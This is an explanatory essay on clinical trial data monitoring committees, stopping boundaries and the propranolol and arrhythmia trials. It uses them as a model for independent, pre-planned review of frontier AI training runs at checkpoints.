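# Clinical trial data monitoring committees and stopping rules as a model for halting AI training runs

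## How trials are monitored and how frontier models are trained

A data monitoring committee is a small group of experts, independent of the company or institution behind a clinical trial, who review its results while it is still running and advise whether it should continue. They see how treated and untreated patients compare, which almost nobody else may see until the trial ends, and check the results against limits that the trial's planners set before the first patient enrolled. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, face a similar decision. Training such a model takes weeks or months of continuous computation, during which the company can test what the model can do and decide whether to go on. It is an open question whether independence, pre-set limits and access to interim results could work for AI training, and the answer may differ for each.

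### Why anyone looks before the end

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the treatment under study or to a control group that gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference at the end that is too large for chance to explain is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Many trials are also blinded, meaning neither the participants nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, so their hopes and worries about it cannot affect the care doctors give or the symptoms patients report.

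Blinding, which hides who received which treatment, prevents the people closest to the patients from seeing some harms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, gives the example of a diabetes drug trial in its guidance to companies, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so a doctor who sees one during the trial cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Suppose the trial has produced 45 heart attacks. Listed together, they could be attributed to diabetes, even if 30 occurred in the treated group and 15 in a control group of the same size, which suggests that the drug is dangerous. Only someone who is unblinded, meaning able to see which treatment each group received and how each group fares, can notice this difference.

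An interim analysis, which examines the results collected before the trial is complete, can also show that the treatment works so well that the control group is missing a substantial benefit. Or it can suggest futility, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show an effect even if it runs to the end.

Checking results during a trial can create problems. Investigators who learn of an early trend may change whom they recruit or how closely they watch their patients. Early estimates also swing widely, and every extra check raises the chance of a convincing but false result. Statisticians handle this second problem with stopping boundaries, which are values fixed in advance. If an interim result crosses a boundary, the trial should stop.

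### The committee from appointment to recommendation

Some trials had monitoring committees by the early 1960s. An outside advisory group formally proposed them in May 1967 in what is now known as the Greenberg Report, which advised the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on how to run large studies across many hospitals. According to FDA's summary, the group reasoned that participants' safety required someone to watch the accumulating data, and that people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about what they saw. NIH applied the idea first to its heart trials. Few drug companies adopted it until the 1990s, when they began to run more trials in which death was the outcome being measured and more trials with government partners whose rules called for a committee.

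The sponsor, the company or institution that runs and pays for the trial, generally appoints the committee's members. A committee may have as few as three. Most are clinicians who know the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease, or a close relative of one, who is not a participant in the trial. FDA advises sponsors to exclude the trial's own investigators, anyone with a financial stake in the result, and people known for strong views on the treatment. It also acknowledges that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, because the sponsor chooses the members, gives them their task and pays them.

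Stricter rules on conflicts of interest could exclude many of the most qualified people, because those who understand a disease best have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for it. Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) warned in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* that few qualified members would remain if sponsors took concerns about conflicts to extremes. They found that demand for qualified members already seemed to exceed supply, based on focus groups, an expert meeting and a survey of 143 committee members and organisers.

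Before the trial enrols anyone, the sponsor and the committee should agree on a charter that sets out when the committee meets, who may attend, who sees which data, and how the committee delivers its advice. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its guidance, adds that the charter should state the specific questions before the committee and the recommendations it can make. Calis and colleagues want the charter to be short. The people who run a trial must follow its protocol, or master plan, and document any departure from it. The charter should work more as a set of guiding principles, since nobody can foresee every situation a committee will meet. FDA observes that charters have instead grown longer and more detailed.

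A separate statistical monitoring plan sets out the stopping boundaries. Usually the sponsor proposes the plan and the committee reviews it before it becomes final, so that the members agree in advance to be guided by it. The FDA typically asks for a copy before monitoring begins.

A statistician, or a team that Calis and colleagues call a Statistical Data Analysis Center, receives the raw data throughout the trial, prepares tables comparing the groups for the committee, and runs any further analyses the committee requests. Calis and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a sponsor to limit the scope of this work by contract. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership that issues recommendations on trial practice, says the committee should also be free to order an unplanned analysis or call an extra meeting without telling the sponsor (CTTI, 2025).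 Otherwise, a sudden request for more figures on liver damage, for example, would suggest to the sponsor that the committee had seen a possible safety problem.

There is some dispute about who should employ the statistician. Traditionally the trial's own statistician both helped manage the trial and reported to the committee, and FDA grants that this has mostly worked well. But when the trial's leaders consider changing its design, a statistician who knows the interim results cannot give an opinion uninfluenced by them, even without revealing them. FDA therefore considers the best protection to be a statistician from outside the sponsor who takes no part in such discussions.

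Committee meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor's representatives and the investigators can attend the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts and missing data, with figures combined across the trial's groups. Only the committee members and the reporting statistician stay for the closed session, where they review the results for each group. FDA worries that even facial expressions and body language could leak information. The committee keeps the closed-session minutes confidential until the trial is over.

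FDA recommends against showing the committee only "Group A" and "Group B", as some people have argued for. A recognizable side effect would reveal which group got the drug, so to prevent this the statistician would have to code side effects differently from benefits, and the members could then no longer weigh one against the other. Coding also offers little protection, since FDA's draft revision treats results split into A and B as unblinded.

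Crossing a boundary does not automatically stop the trial. FDA notes that the committee will usually recommend stopping but has no obligation to. For example, a safety problem may begin to emerge around the time the benefit crosses its boundary, and the members then have to use their judgement. If they recommend stopping for benefit before the result reaches the boundary, and the sponsor stops the trial, the planned false alarm rate (the chance that the rule calls for stopping when no effect exists) no longer holds, and the result becomes hard to interpret. The committee can usually recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than it would demand for benefit.

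Planners also cannot write a boundary for every harm, because they cannot list every side effect in advance. FDA therefore wants committees to see all kinds of adverse events by treatment group, including kinds nobody predicted. With dozens of categories, a few will differ between the groups by chance, and the members have to allow for that too.

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial, and the written report can be a single sentence. Otherwise the committee may recommend stopping, lowering the dose, excluding a vulnerable subgroup, or suspending enrolment until it can resolve some uncertainty. It should give the sponsor only the data the sponsor needs to decide. Calis and colleagues prefer consensus to voting. They want the recommendation to go to senior people with authority to act on it, not to the team running the trial, who often have an interest in seeing it finish.

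### What stands behind the advice

In almost all cases the committee is advisory and cannot stop a trial itself. FDA writes that it will "rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make", and the 2024 draft also states that the final decision belongs to the sponsor. According to CTTI, if the sponsor and committee disagree, they should first try to settle the matter between themselves. If they fail, the sponsor should decide, then send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and ethics boards, who may act on their own reading of the dispute.

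In the United States, an ethics board called an institutional review board must approve the research at each trial site, keeps it under review, and can withdraw its approval. The board generally does not see unblinded results, so it may first learn of a problem from the data monitoring committee's recommendation. For NIH-supported trials, the local board must also be satisfied at the outset that the monitoring plan is adequate, and it can ask for changes such as adding outside members (Dixon, Freedman and colleagues, 2006, *Guidelines for data and safety monitoring for clinical trials not requiring traditional data monitoring committees*).

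When a data monitoring committee recommends a change because of serious and unexpected harms, the sponsor must determine whether it has to report them. If it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harms, it must notify FDA, which can halt a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold.

For a commercial sponsor, though, the stronger reason not to sideline its committee is probably that it needs the trial to convince the regulator that its product works. If the sponsor's managers look at the interim comparison and then alter the trial, they may introduce biases that, as FDA warns, nobody can measure or correct, and the results may become uninterpretable. After the study is complete, FDA may also ask for the committee's records and the data behind each interim analysis.

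Publication also exposes a trial's monitoring to scrutiny, but more slowly. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard that many medical journals ask authors to follow, authors have to explain any interim analyses and stopping rules. FDA recommends that trial reports also disclose whether anyone managing the trial had access to interim data. CTTI encourages committee members to publish instructive cases afterwards, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. All of this works only because other institutions can refuse approval, discount the evidence or ask awkward questions. Without those institutions, a similar committee for AI training could only give advice.

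### The rules in force

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which investigators may enrol patients without their consent. The FDA generally recommends one for other controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, but not for most early or short studies. Some government funders require committees for their own trials.

The 2006 guidance still applies. In July 2026, FDA listed it as final and described the February 2024 draft as neither final nor in effect. The draft is firmer on independence from the sponsor, which FDA now calls critical, having discussed its "desirability" and listed its advantages in 2006. FDA also describes the spread of monitoring committees to trials of modest size and some early trials in serious diseases, and the use of single committees to oversee a drug's whole development programme.

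The international standard is the good clinical practice guideline E6(R3) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. ICH adopted it on 6 January 2025 (ICH, 2025), and a second annex followed in June 2026. According to the CRC Toolkit, a website for trial coordinators, it took effect in the European Union in July 2025 and FDA published it in September 2025. Under the guideline's definition, which the Association of Clinical Research Professionals reproduces in *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, the sponsor "may" establish a committee to review progress, safety and the critical measures of benefit, and to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

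Another guideline, ICH's draft *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers adaptive trials, whose planners specify in advance how interim results may change the design. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation in June 2025. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, it would have sponsors include records of the committee's deliberations.

Data monitoring committees became normal practice largely without being required by law. Funders wanted them, ethics boards asked about them, and companies found that they made trial results more believable.

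### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, software feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and has it predict each next word or word fragment. The software measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

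Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and afterwards use reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or solving a mathematical problem, and an automatic test, a second model or a human rater scores each attempt. The software adjusts the weights to make behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The model often uses tools in this stage, running code or searching for information over many steps. The term "training run" covers the whole continuous computation.

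The software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, a copy of the current model along with the settings needed to resume training from that point. Checkpoints were originally a way to avoid repeating months of computation after a chip failure, but engineers can also load the copy onto other machines and test it while training continues.

Developers can track the loss throughout training. Sets of questions in mathematics, programming or science take minutes or hours to run. Other tests check for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a computer network, or for behaviour such as deceiving the people who run the test. The most informative tests give the model long pieces of independent work, and skilled people can need days or weeks to prepare and grade them. Developers cannot run every test at every checkpoint.

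The results are also harder to interpret than a count of deaths. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining fails many tests because nobody has yet trained it to answer questions. Testers have to give it some extra training, suitable prompts and tools before its abilities show. If the score is still low, they may not know whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out.

A training run also differs from a trial in its basic design. It has no control group, so testers compare a checkpoint with an earlier checkpoint, a previous model, or a fixed level of ability. It also has no blinding, and the developer's engineers see every result as it arrives and use it to adjust the data or settings during the run. A trial sponsor that did the same would ruin its own evidence. Trials use closed sessions and separate statisticians largely to keep the sponsor from seeing interim results,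 whereas in AI the difficulty is getting anyone outside the developer to see them.

Dixon and colleagues observe that data monitoring committees rarely review a trial more than twice a year, and a whole training run can finish between two such reviews. Short clinical trials have the same problem, and one remedy FDA suggests is to build in pauses so that the committee can review the data before the next group of participants enrols. A checkpoint is a good place for such a pause in a training run. The developer loses time and the use of some very expensive chips, but can resume from the saved copy later. A trial that has stopped and announced its results can seldom restart, because few patients or doctors would then accept random assignment to a treatment. A false alarm should therefore do less harm in a training run, at least if competitors are not pulling ahead in the meantime.

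### The ingredients to test

Dixon and colleagues rank monitoring arrangements by how independent they are and how much their designers planned in advance. The arrangements range from a chartered committee to a lead investigator who follows the trial with a few colleagues and adjusts it informally. They point out that the informal approach has worked in a large majority of trials, and that the argument for anything stricter rests on the trials where it did not. They also consider tight restrictions on who sees the interim results a defining feature of a full committee.

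A training run can be tested for three features of trial monitoring. Independence means that the people who judge the results gain nothing from the run's continuing and do not answer to anyone who does. Pre-set boundaries mean that the developer writes down, before the run begins, which results would call for a halt. Unblinded interim access means that the judges see the actual test results from the checkpoints, complete and early enough to act on, instead of having to rely on the developer's summary.

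## The 1981 beta-blocker trial and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a treatment has no effect. Researchers who test the results once, at the end, at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly find an effect in 5% of such trials. If they test at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as one result is significant at that level, they will wrongly find an effect in about 14%. Five independent tests would raise the figure to 23%, but each test in a trial includes all the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

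The British statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues had worked on this problem since the 1950s, but most doctors would have found their papers too mathematical. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit Armitage's former trainee Klim McPherson with explaining it to clinicians in a two-page note. McPherson showed that ten looks at the data raise the false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter significance threshold of 1.07% at every look brings it back to 5%. Later boundaries divide the 5% among the looks differently.

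### The z-score

Statisticians usually write a boundary as a z-score, which is the observed difference between the groups divided by the typical difference that chance alone would produce. In FDA's diabetes example, the heart attacks split 30 to 15 between two groups of equal size. If the drug had no effect on the heart, each of the 45 heart attacks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the typical difference would be the square root of 45, or about 6.7. The actual difference is 15, so the z-score is 15 divided by 6.7, or 2.24.

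When a treatment has no effect, the z-score falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials. The usual 5% standard therefore requires a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. Statisticians call this test two-sided because it counts both benefit and harm. A score at least as extreme as 2.24 would occur by chance in about one trial in 40. That would be fairly convincing in a single test at the end of a trial, but less convincing at the first of several looks at the data.

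### Deriving the O'Brien-Fleming boundary

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published their boundary in 1979. Suppose a committee plans K looks, with the same amount of new data arriving before each one. At each look, a statistician could calculate a z-score from the new data alone. If the treatment has no effect, these scores are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 1. The sum of the first k scores has a typical size of only √k, because positive and negative scores partly cancel. Dividing that sum by √k gives the ordinary z-score for all the data so far.

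O'Brien and Fleming set one fixed limit, L, on the running total. The committee considers stopping if the total goes above L or below −L at any look. In terms of the ordinary z-score, the limit at look k is L divided by √k, so it falls as the trial goes on. If L is written as C√K, the boundary becomes:

z(k) = C × √(K/k)

At the last look k equals K, so C is the final boundary. C has no simple formula, so statisticians calculate numerically how often a trial of a useless treatment would cross the boundary at any of its looks, and adjust C until the rate is 5%. For five looks, C is 2.04 and L is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. Dividing L by the square roots of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives boundaries of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

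If the treatment had no real effect, about one trial in 200,000 would cross the first of these boundaries by chance. With 45 heart attacks in total, crossing it would take a split of about 38 to 7, so a split of 30 to 15 would fall far short. By the last look the boundary is only slightly above 1.96, so the four earlier looks make the final test little stricter than it would have been without them.

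### Two alternatives

Stuart Pocock had proposed a simpler boundary in 1977, with the same value at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. A trial can stop much more easily at the early looks under Pocock's rule, but it still needs a z-score of 2.41 at the end. A trial that finished with 2.2 would fail, although it would have passed both a single test and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The sponsor therefore has to enrol more patients under Pocock's rule to have the same chance of detecting a real effect.

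The Haybittle-Peto rule uses a high fixed critical value at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives 3.5 as an example of the interim value, while *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (Lai and Su, 2008) gives 3. Results that extreme rarely occur by chance, so the interim looks add very little to the overall false alarm rate. The rule also needs almost no calculation.

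| Look | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 1.96 |

Statisticians argued about these choices through the 1980s and 1990s. According to Gluud and Thorlund, most came to favour the two conservative rules, O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto, only around the end of the 1990s.

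### The propranolol trial

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial was one of the first large trials to use the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, and doctors in the 1970s thought they might help people who had survived a heart attack. Earlier trials had not settled the question because some were too small, one used a drug that turned out to be toxic, and others may have used too low a dose. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), whose predecessor had commissioned the Greenberg Report, therefore sponsored a larger trial of propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors already knew well.

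Friedman, DeMets and Hardy describe the design and the board's deliberations in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*. Investigators enrolled people aged 30 to 69 within three weeks of a heart attack and compared deaths from any cause in the propranolol and placebo groups. The planners expected 18% of the placebo group to die within three years. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a fall to about 13%, after allowing for patients who stopped taking propranolol or started a beta-blocker outside the trial. This required 4,020 patients. The trial enrolled 3,837, which reduced the chance only to 89%. Lai and Su report that 1,916 received propranolol and 1,921 received placebo.

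An independent board planned seven reviews between May 1979 and June 1982. It considered the rules of Pocock and Peto before choosing the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. DeMets and Lan recall that the method was so new that the study team had only a copy of the unpublished paper. The board wanted a boundary that was hard to cross early, when there had been few deaths and the first patients might not resemble later ones. It also wanted a final value close to 1.96, so that the trial would not need more patients and doctors could easily understand the result. The z-score came from the logrank test, which accounts for when patients die as well as how many. Statisticians believed the boundary would work with this test, but did not prove this until later.

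Friedman and colleagues give the boundaries for the fifth and sixth reviews as 2.44 and 2.23. The formula reproduces both when K is 7 and C is 2.063, and the other boundaries below come from the same calculation. Lai and Su report the z-scores.

| Review | Date | z-score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 1979 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| 2 | October 1979 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| 3 | March 1980 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
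| 4 | October 1980 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | April 1981 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| 6 | October 1981 | 2.82 | 2.23 |
| 7 | June 1982 (planned) | – | 2.06 |

A board using the ordinary 5% standard would have had grounds to stop at the second review, two years before this one did. The z-score then barely moved for 18 months. If a drug's benefit is steady, the z-score should rise roughly with the square root of the number of deaths, so a flat score while deaths accumulate means the estimated benefit is shrinking. The early results had probably made propranolol look better than it was.

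The fifth review was difficult. That same month, a Norwegian trial of timolol, a similar drug, reported that deaths among 1,884 heart attack survivors had fallen from 16.2% to 10.4%. The propranolol result was just short of its boundary, at 2.34 against 2.44. The board decided to continue the trial because other beta-blocker trials had given conflicting results and nobody knew the long-term effects. All the patients were at least six months past their heart attack, and there was no evidence that starting a beta-blocker so late would help them, so the board did not think it was withholding a proven treatment from the placebo group. It advised telling the investigators about the timolol result.

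At the sixth review the logrank z-score was 2.82, well above the boundary of 2.23. After an average of about two years, 7.2% of the propranolol group and 9.8% of the placebo group had died, or roughly 138 and 188 people. The simple calculation from the heart attack example divides the gap of 50 deaths by the square root of the total, 326, and gives 2.77, very close to the logrank score.

Pocock's constant for seven looks is about 2.49, so the trial would also have met his criterion for stopping in October 1981. But it would have continued under the Haybittle-Peto rule, with an interim value of either 3 or 3.5.

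### The debate after the crossing

Before deciding what to recommend, the board asked whether nine more months could overturn the result. Its statisticians calculated the conditional power, the probability that the final result would be significant given the data so far. They assumed, pessimistically, that propranolol would have no further benefit. Using the most likely number of future deaths, they found that stopping on this basis would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to at most 5.5%.

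The board also considered how much more precise the estimates would become if the trial continued. Follow-up was complete for the first year and nearly complete for the second, but only about half the patients had reached their third-year visit. Continuing would have cut the standard error of the three-year estimate (its typical chance error) from 0.79 to 0.68 percentage points in the propranolol group and from 1.30 to 0.82 in the placebo group. Friedman and colleagues call this gain modest, although the placebo group's standard error would have fallen by more than a third.

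The board used a checklist by one of its members to consider other possible explanations for the result. The two groups might have differed from the start, doctors might have treated them differently, or investigators might have recorded deaths more completely in one group. None of these seemed to explain the result. The consent form also influenced the discussion, because it had promised patients that the study would stop as soon as propranolol was known to be beneficial. Some argued that the board had to keep that promise now that the result had crossed the boundary.

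Those who wanted to continue the trial pointed out that patients would take the drug indefinitely, but there was almost no data beyond three years. More time would also have given better information on subgroups and outcomes other than death. They also worried that doctors would find a shortened trial less persuasive after the mixed results of earlier trials, though the timolol trial reduced this concern.

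The board recommended stopping "in a closely divided vote", even though its members had the same data and the results had clearly crossed the boundary. NHLBI accepted the recommendation. Friedman and colleagues add that when a vote is this close, the sponsor must also use its own judgement, and that a sponsor that rejects a recommendation must explain why openly.

NHLBI's summary, *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, recommended at least three years of propranolol after a recent heart attack for patients who could safely take it. Treatment has changed a great deal since. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction*, a 2026 review, describes trials in Norway and Denmark in which more than nine in ten patients had a procedure to open their blocked arteries. Among 5,574 patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well, death rates were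 similar with a beta-blocker (4.2%) and without one (4.4%), though patients on the drug had fewer new heart attacks.

### Looks at unplanned times

After the trial, some statisticians criticised how the board had used the boundary. The formula assumes that the same amount of evidence arrives between looks, but the board met on a calendar schedule and the number of deaths between meetings varied. DeMets and Lan report that in simulations such variation usually made little difference to the false alarm rate of an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. An extra meeting a month after the sixth review would have been harder to handle, because the boundary was designed for seven looks and nobody had a rule for an eighth.

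K. K. Gordon Lan and David DeMets, who both worked on the trial's statistics, proposed a solution in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (1983): fixing a spending function in advance instead of a list of boundaries. The function sets how much of the permitted false alarm rate the committee may have used by each stage of the trial. Its input is the information fraction, t, which runs from 0 to 1. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end.

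At the first look, the statistician calculates t, reads off the probability the function allows, and sets the boundary so that a useless treatment would cross it with exactly that probability. At the next look, the function allows a larger total. The statistician subtracts the probability already used and sets the new boundary so that a useless treatment would have exactly the remaining probability of crossing for the first time at this look. The calculation uses only the present and past looks, so the committee does not have to decide in advance when or how often to meet.

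A two-sided 5% rule leaves 2.5% for false findings of benefit and 2.5% for false findings of harm. To imitate O'Brien-Fleming on one side, the function is:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a z-score falls below x when the treatment has no effect. The function gives only about 0.15% at the halfway point and the full 2.5% at t = 1. With five equally spaced looks, the boundaries are 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the original O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. Another function approximates Pocock's rule and uses 62% of the allowance by halfway.

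A committee could abuse this flexibility by meeting more often once it saw a result approaching the boundary. DeMets and Lan describe research showing that, with the usual spending functions, even more than doubling the number of looks after a strong trend appeared had very little effect on the false alarm rate. Deliberately exploiting the method could double the rate, but only with an unusual spending function. The method would suit a training run, where useful test results rarely arrive at even intervals, if someone could define the information fraction.

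### Why committees treat a boundary as a guideline

A z-score measures how easily chance could explain one difference, usually in one outcome. It cannot show whether hospitals reported deaths late, whether the groups received different care, or whether a benefit in the first year will last five years. DeMets and Lan therefore warn against treating boundaries as absolute rules. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 case studies and draws the same lesson from all of them, that no rule or algorithm can replace a committee's judgement.

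Committees have sometimes let trials continue well past a stopping boundary. The CHARM programme compared the drug candesartan with placebo in three trials of patients with chronic heart failure. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the programme met its stopping criterion by the fourth interim analysis, when candesartan appeared to have cut deaths by 24%. The committee let the trials continue, and the final reduction was 9%. If the trials had stopped early, doctors would have greatly overestimated the drug's effect on survival.

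Continuing a trial past a boundary, unlike stopping too soon for benefit, does not raise the false alarm rate as long as the final analysis still has to pass its own test. But patients in the control group may go without an effective treatment for months while the trial continues.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

The fall from 24% to 9% in CHARM fits a general pattern, in which a trial is most likely to cross its boundary when chance has inflated the estimate. A strict early boundary increases this inflation in the few trials that cross it. In the example of 45 heart attacks, a committee could stop a trial of a protective drug at the first look only after a split of about 38 to 7. The estimate would then be that the drug prevents more than 80% of heart attacks. If the true figure were 20%, most of the apparent benefit would be luck, even though the drug did work.

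Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, estimated the exaggeration by matching 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. They compared the trials' relative risks, meaning the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would show about 43%. If the completed trials showed no benefit, the stopped ones would typically show a 29% reduction.

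The size of the exaggeration depended heavily on the number of events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever outcome had led to the stop). The ratio was 0.37, a very large exaggeration, in trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in those with more than 500. The propranolol trial, with about 326 deaths, falls in the middle group, although its 26.5% reduction in deaths was not far above the 21% its planners had expected. Most of the stopped trials had a formal stopping rule, but having one made no significant difference to the exaggeration once Bassler and colleagues allowed for the number of events. They recommend rules that require a large number of events before a committee can consider stopping.

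Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that Bassler and colleagues had grouped the trials by their results and then presented the difference between the groups as a finding. They compared this to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the trial and then announcing that the treatment worked. In another letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes pointed out that bias is a property of a procedure, which has to be judged on all the trials that use it. Under the same stopping rule, some trials stop early when chance has inflated the measured benefit, while others run to the end and find a smaller one. The average across all of them is about right. On this view, leaving out the trials that stopped early would itself create a bias.

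Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, questioned some of the matching. For the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, two of the three comparison trials had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread, whereas the trial that reported early tested the drug after surgery. They also argued that with a fatal disease, getting an effective treatment to patients sooner matters more than knowing exactly how effective it is. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials which stop early tend to overestimate the benefit, but said that statistical methods can correct this and that researchers should use them more often. They added that when lives are at stake, a modest overestimate is a poor reason to keep assigning patients to a worse treatment. DeMets and Fleming had helped develop the methods in dispute, DeMets with Lan and Fleming with O'Brien.

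In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori cited a second comparison from the original paper, between the stopped trials and all trials on the same question, including the stopped ones. This comparison largely answers the complaint about sorting, and the ratio was still 0.85. At that ratio, a true 20% reduction would appear to be 32%. They maintained that early stopping is ethically problematic when a trial has fewer than about 500 events and patients need an accurate estimate to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms and costs.

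The critics are right that 0.71 overstates the problem, because the comparison leaves out the trials in which chance favoured the treatment. But their argument is about averages, so it is little help to a doctor whose only evidence is one trial that stopped early. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary limits how often a committee will stop a trial for an effect that does not exist, but it does not make the estimate at stopping accurate. Anyone who needs to know the size of the effect has to correct that estimate or wait for more data.

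## The 1989 arrhythmia trial: stopping for harm

The propranolol board had to decide when the evidence of benefit was strong enough to stop the trial. A few years later NHLBI sponsored another trial in heart attack survivors, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which patients taking two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes what the trial's board knew at each meeting.

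### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

The ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, sometimes contract too early. Studies had linked frequent premature beats with a fourfold higher death rate in people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively, and patients tolerated both better than older drugs. Many doctors concluded that these two drugs would also prevent sudden deaths, although no trial had shown this.

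The FDA had approved both drugs for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to people with mild symptoms or none. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recalls a vigorous marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the risk that the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers.

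Doctors were relying on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. A surrogate can mislead even when it predicts deaths well. If a damaged heart causes both the premature beats and the deaths, a drug can suppress the beats without reducing the risk of death, or can add a new risk.

CAST tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, which the FDA had not yet approved. A pilot study in about 500 patients had confirmed that all three suppressed premature beats and found no major toxicity. The planners assumed that 11% of patients would die suddenly within three years, and wanted 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths.

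Before randomisation, investigators gave each patient one or more of the drugs, without blinding, to find one that removed at least 80% of the premature beats. Patients who responded then received either that drug or a matching placebo. Patients whose rhythm got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs did not enter the main trial. CAST therefore tested the drugs in the people for whom they seemed to work best.

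### Adding a boundary for harm

The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, at the 5% level. They reasoned that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that no board would let patients keep dying until harm was proven. But a one-sided 5% test also lowers the z-score needed to show benefit from the usual 1.96 to 1.64.

The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and recommended a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which restored the critical value of 1.96. This reduced the chance of detecting the expected benefit from 90% to about 85%. The board also recommended a second boundary for harm, as far below zero as the boundary for benefit was above it. It called this boundary advisory because members wanted to be free to stop before a harmful trend crossed it, or to continue after one did. According to DeMets and Friedman,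 the members did not expect to need it.

Both boundaries used Lan and DeMets's spending method. The information fraction was the number of sudden deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end of the trial. The planners first expected 425 and later reduced this to 300 because fewer placebo patients were dying than they had assumed.

### The interim looks

In January 1988, before it had any results, the board decided to remain partly blinded. Its tables would compare the groups under code names to keep members objective, but the board could ask for the key to the names when needed.

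The first results came in September 1988, when 1,147 patients had entered the main trial. Three of the 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on "Drug Y". Board members could see the large imbalance but didn't know which group was taking the placebo, so the drugs might have been preventing most sudden deaths or causing them. The board noted that 22 deaths were only about 5% of the expected total and that the trial was meant to study long-term use. It made no recommendation, kept the group labels coded and planned to meet again in six months.

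Staff at the trial's coordinating centre continued to summarise the data every month. In late January 1989 they told the sponsor, NHLBI, that the results had become more extreme, and on 13 February they showed it unblinded tables. The board, which monitored the trial on NHLBI's behalf, learned which group was which only in a conference call on 2 March, more than two weeks later. Its members asked for a check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and for a search of every clinic for unreported deaths.

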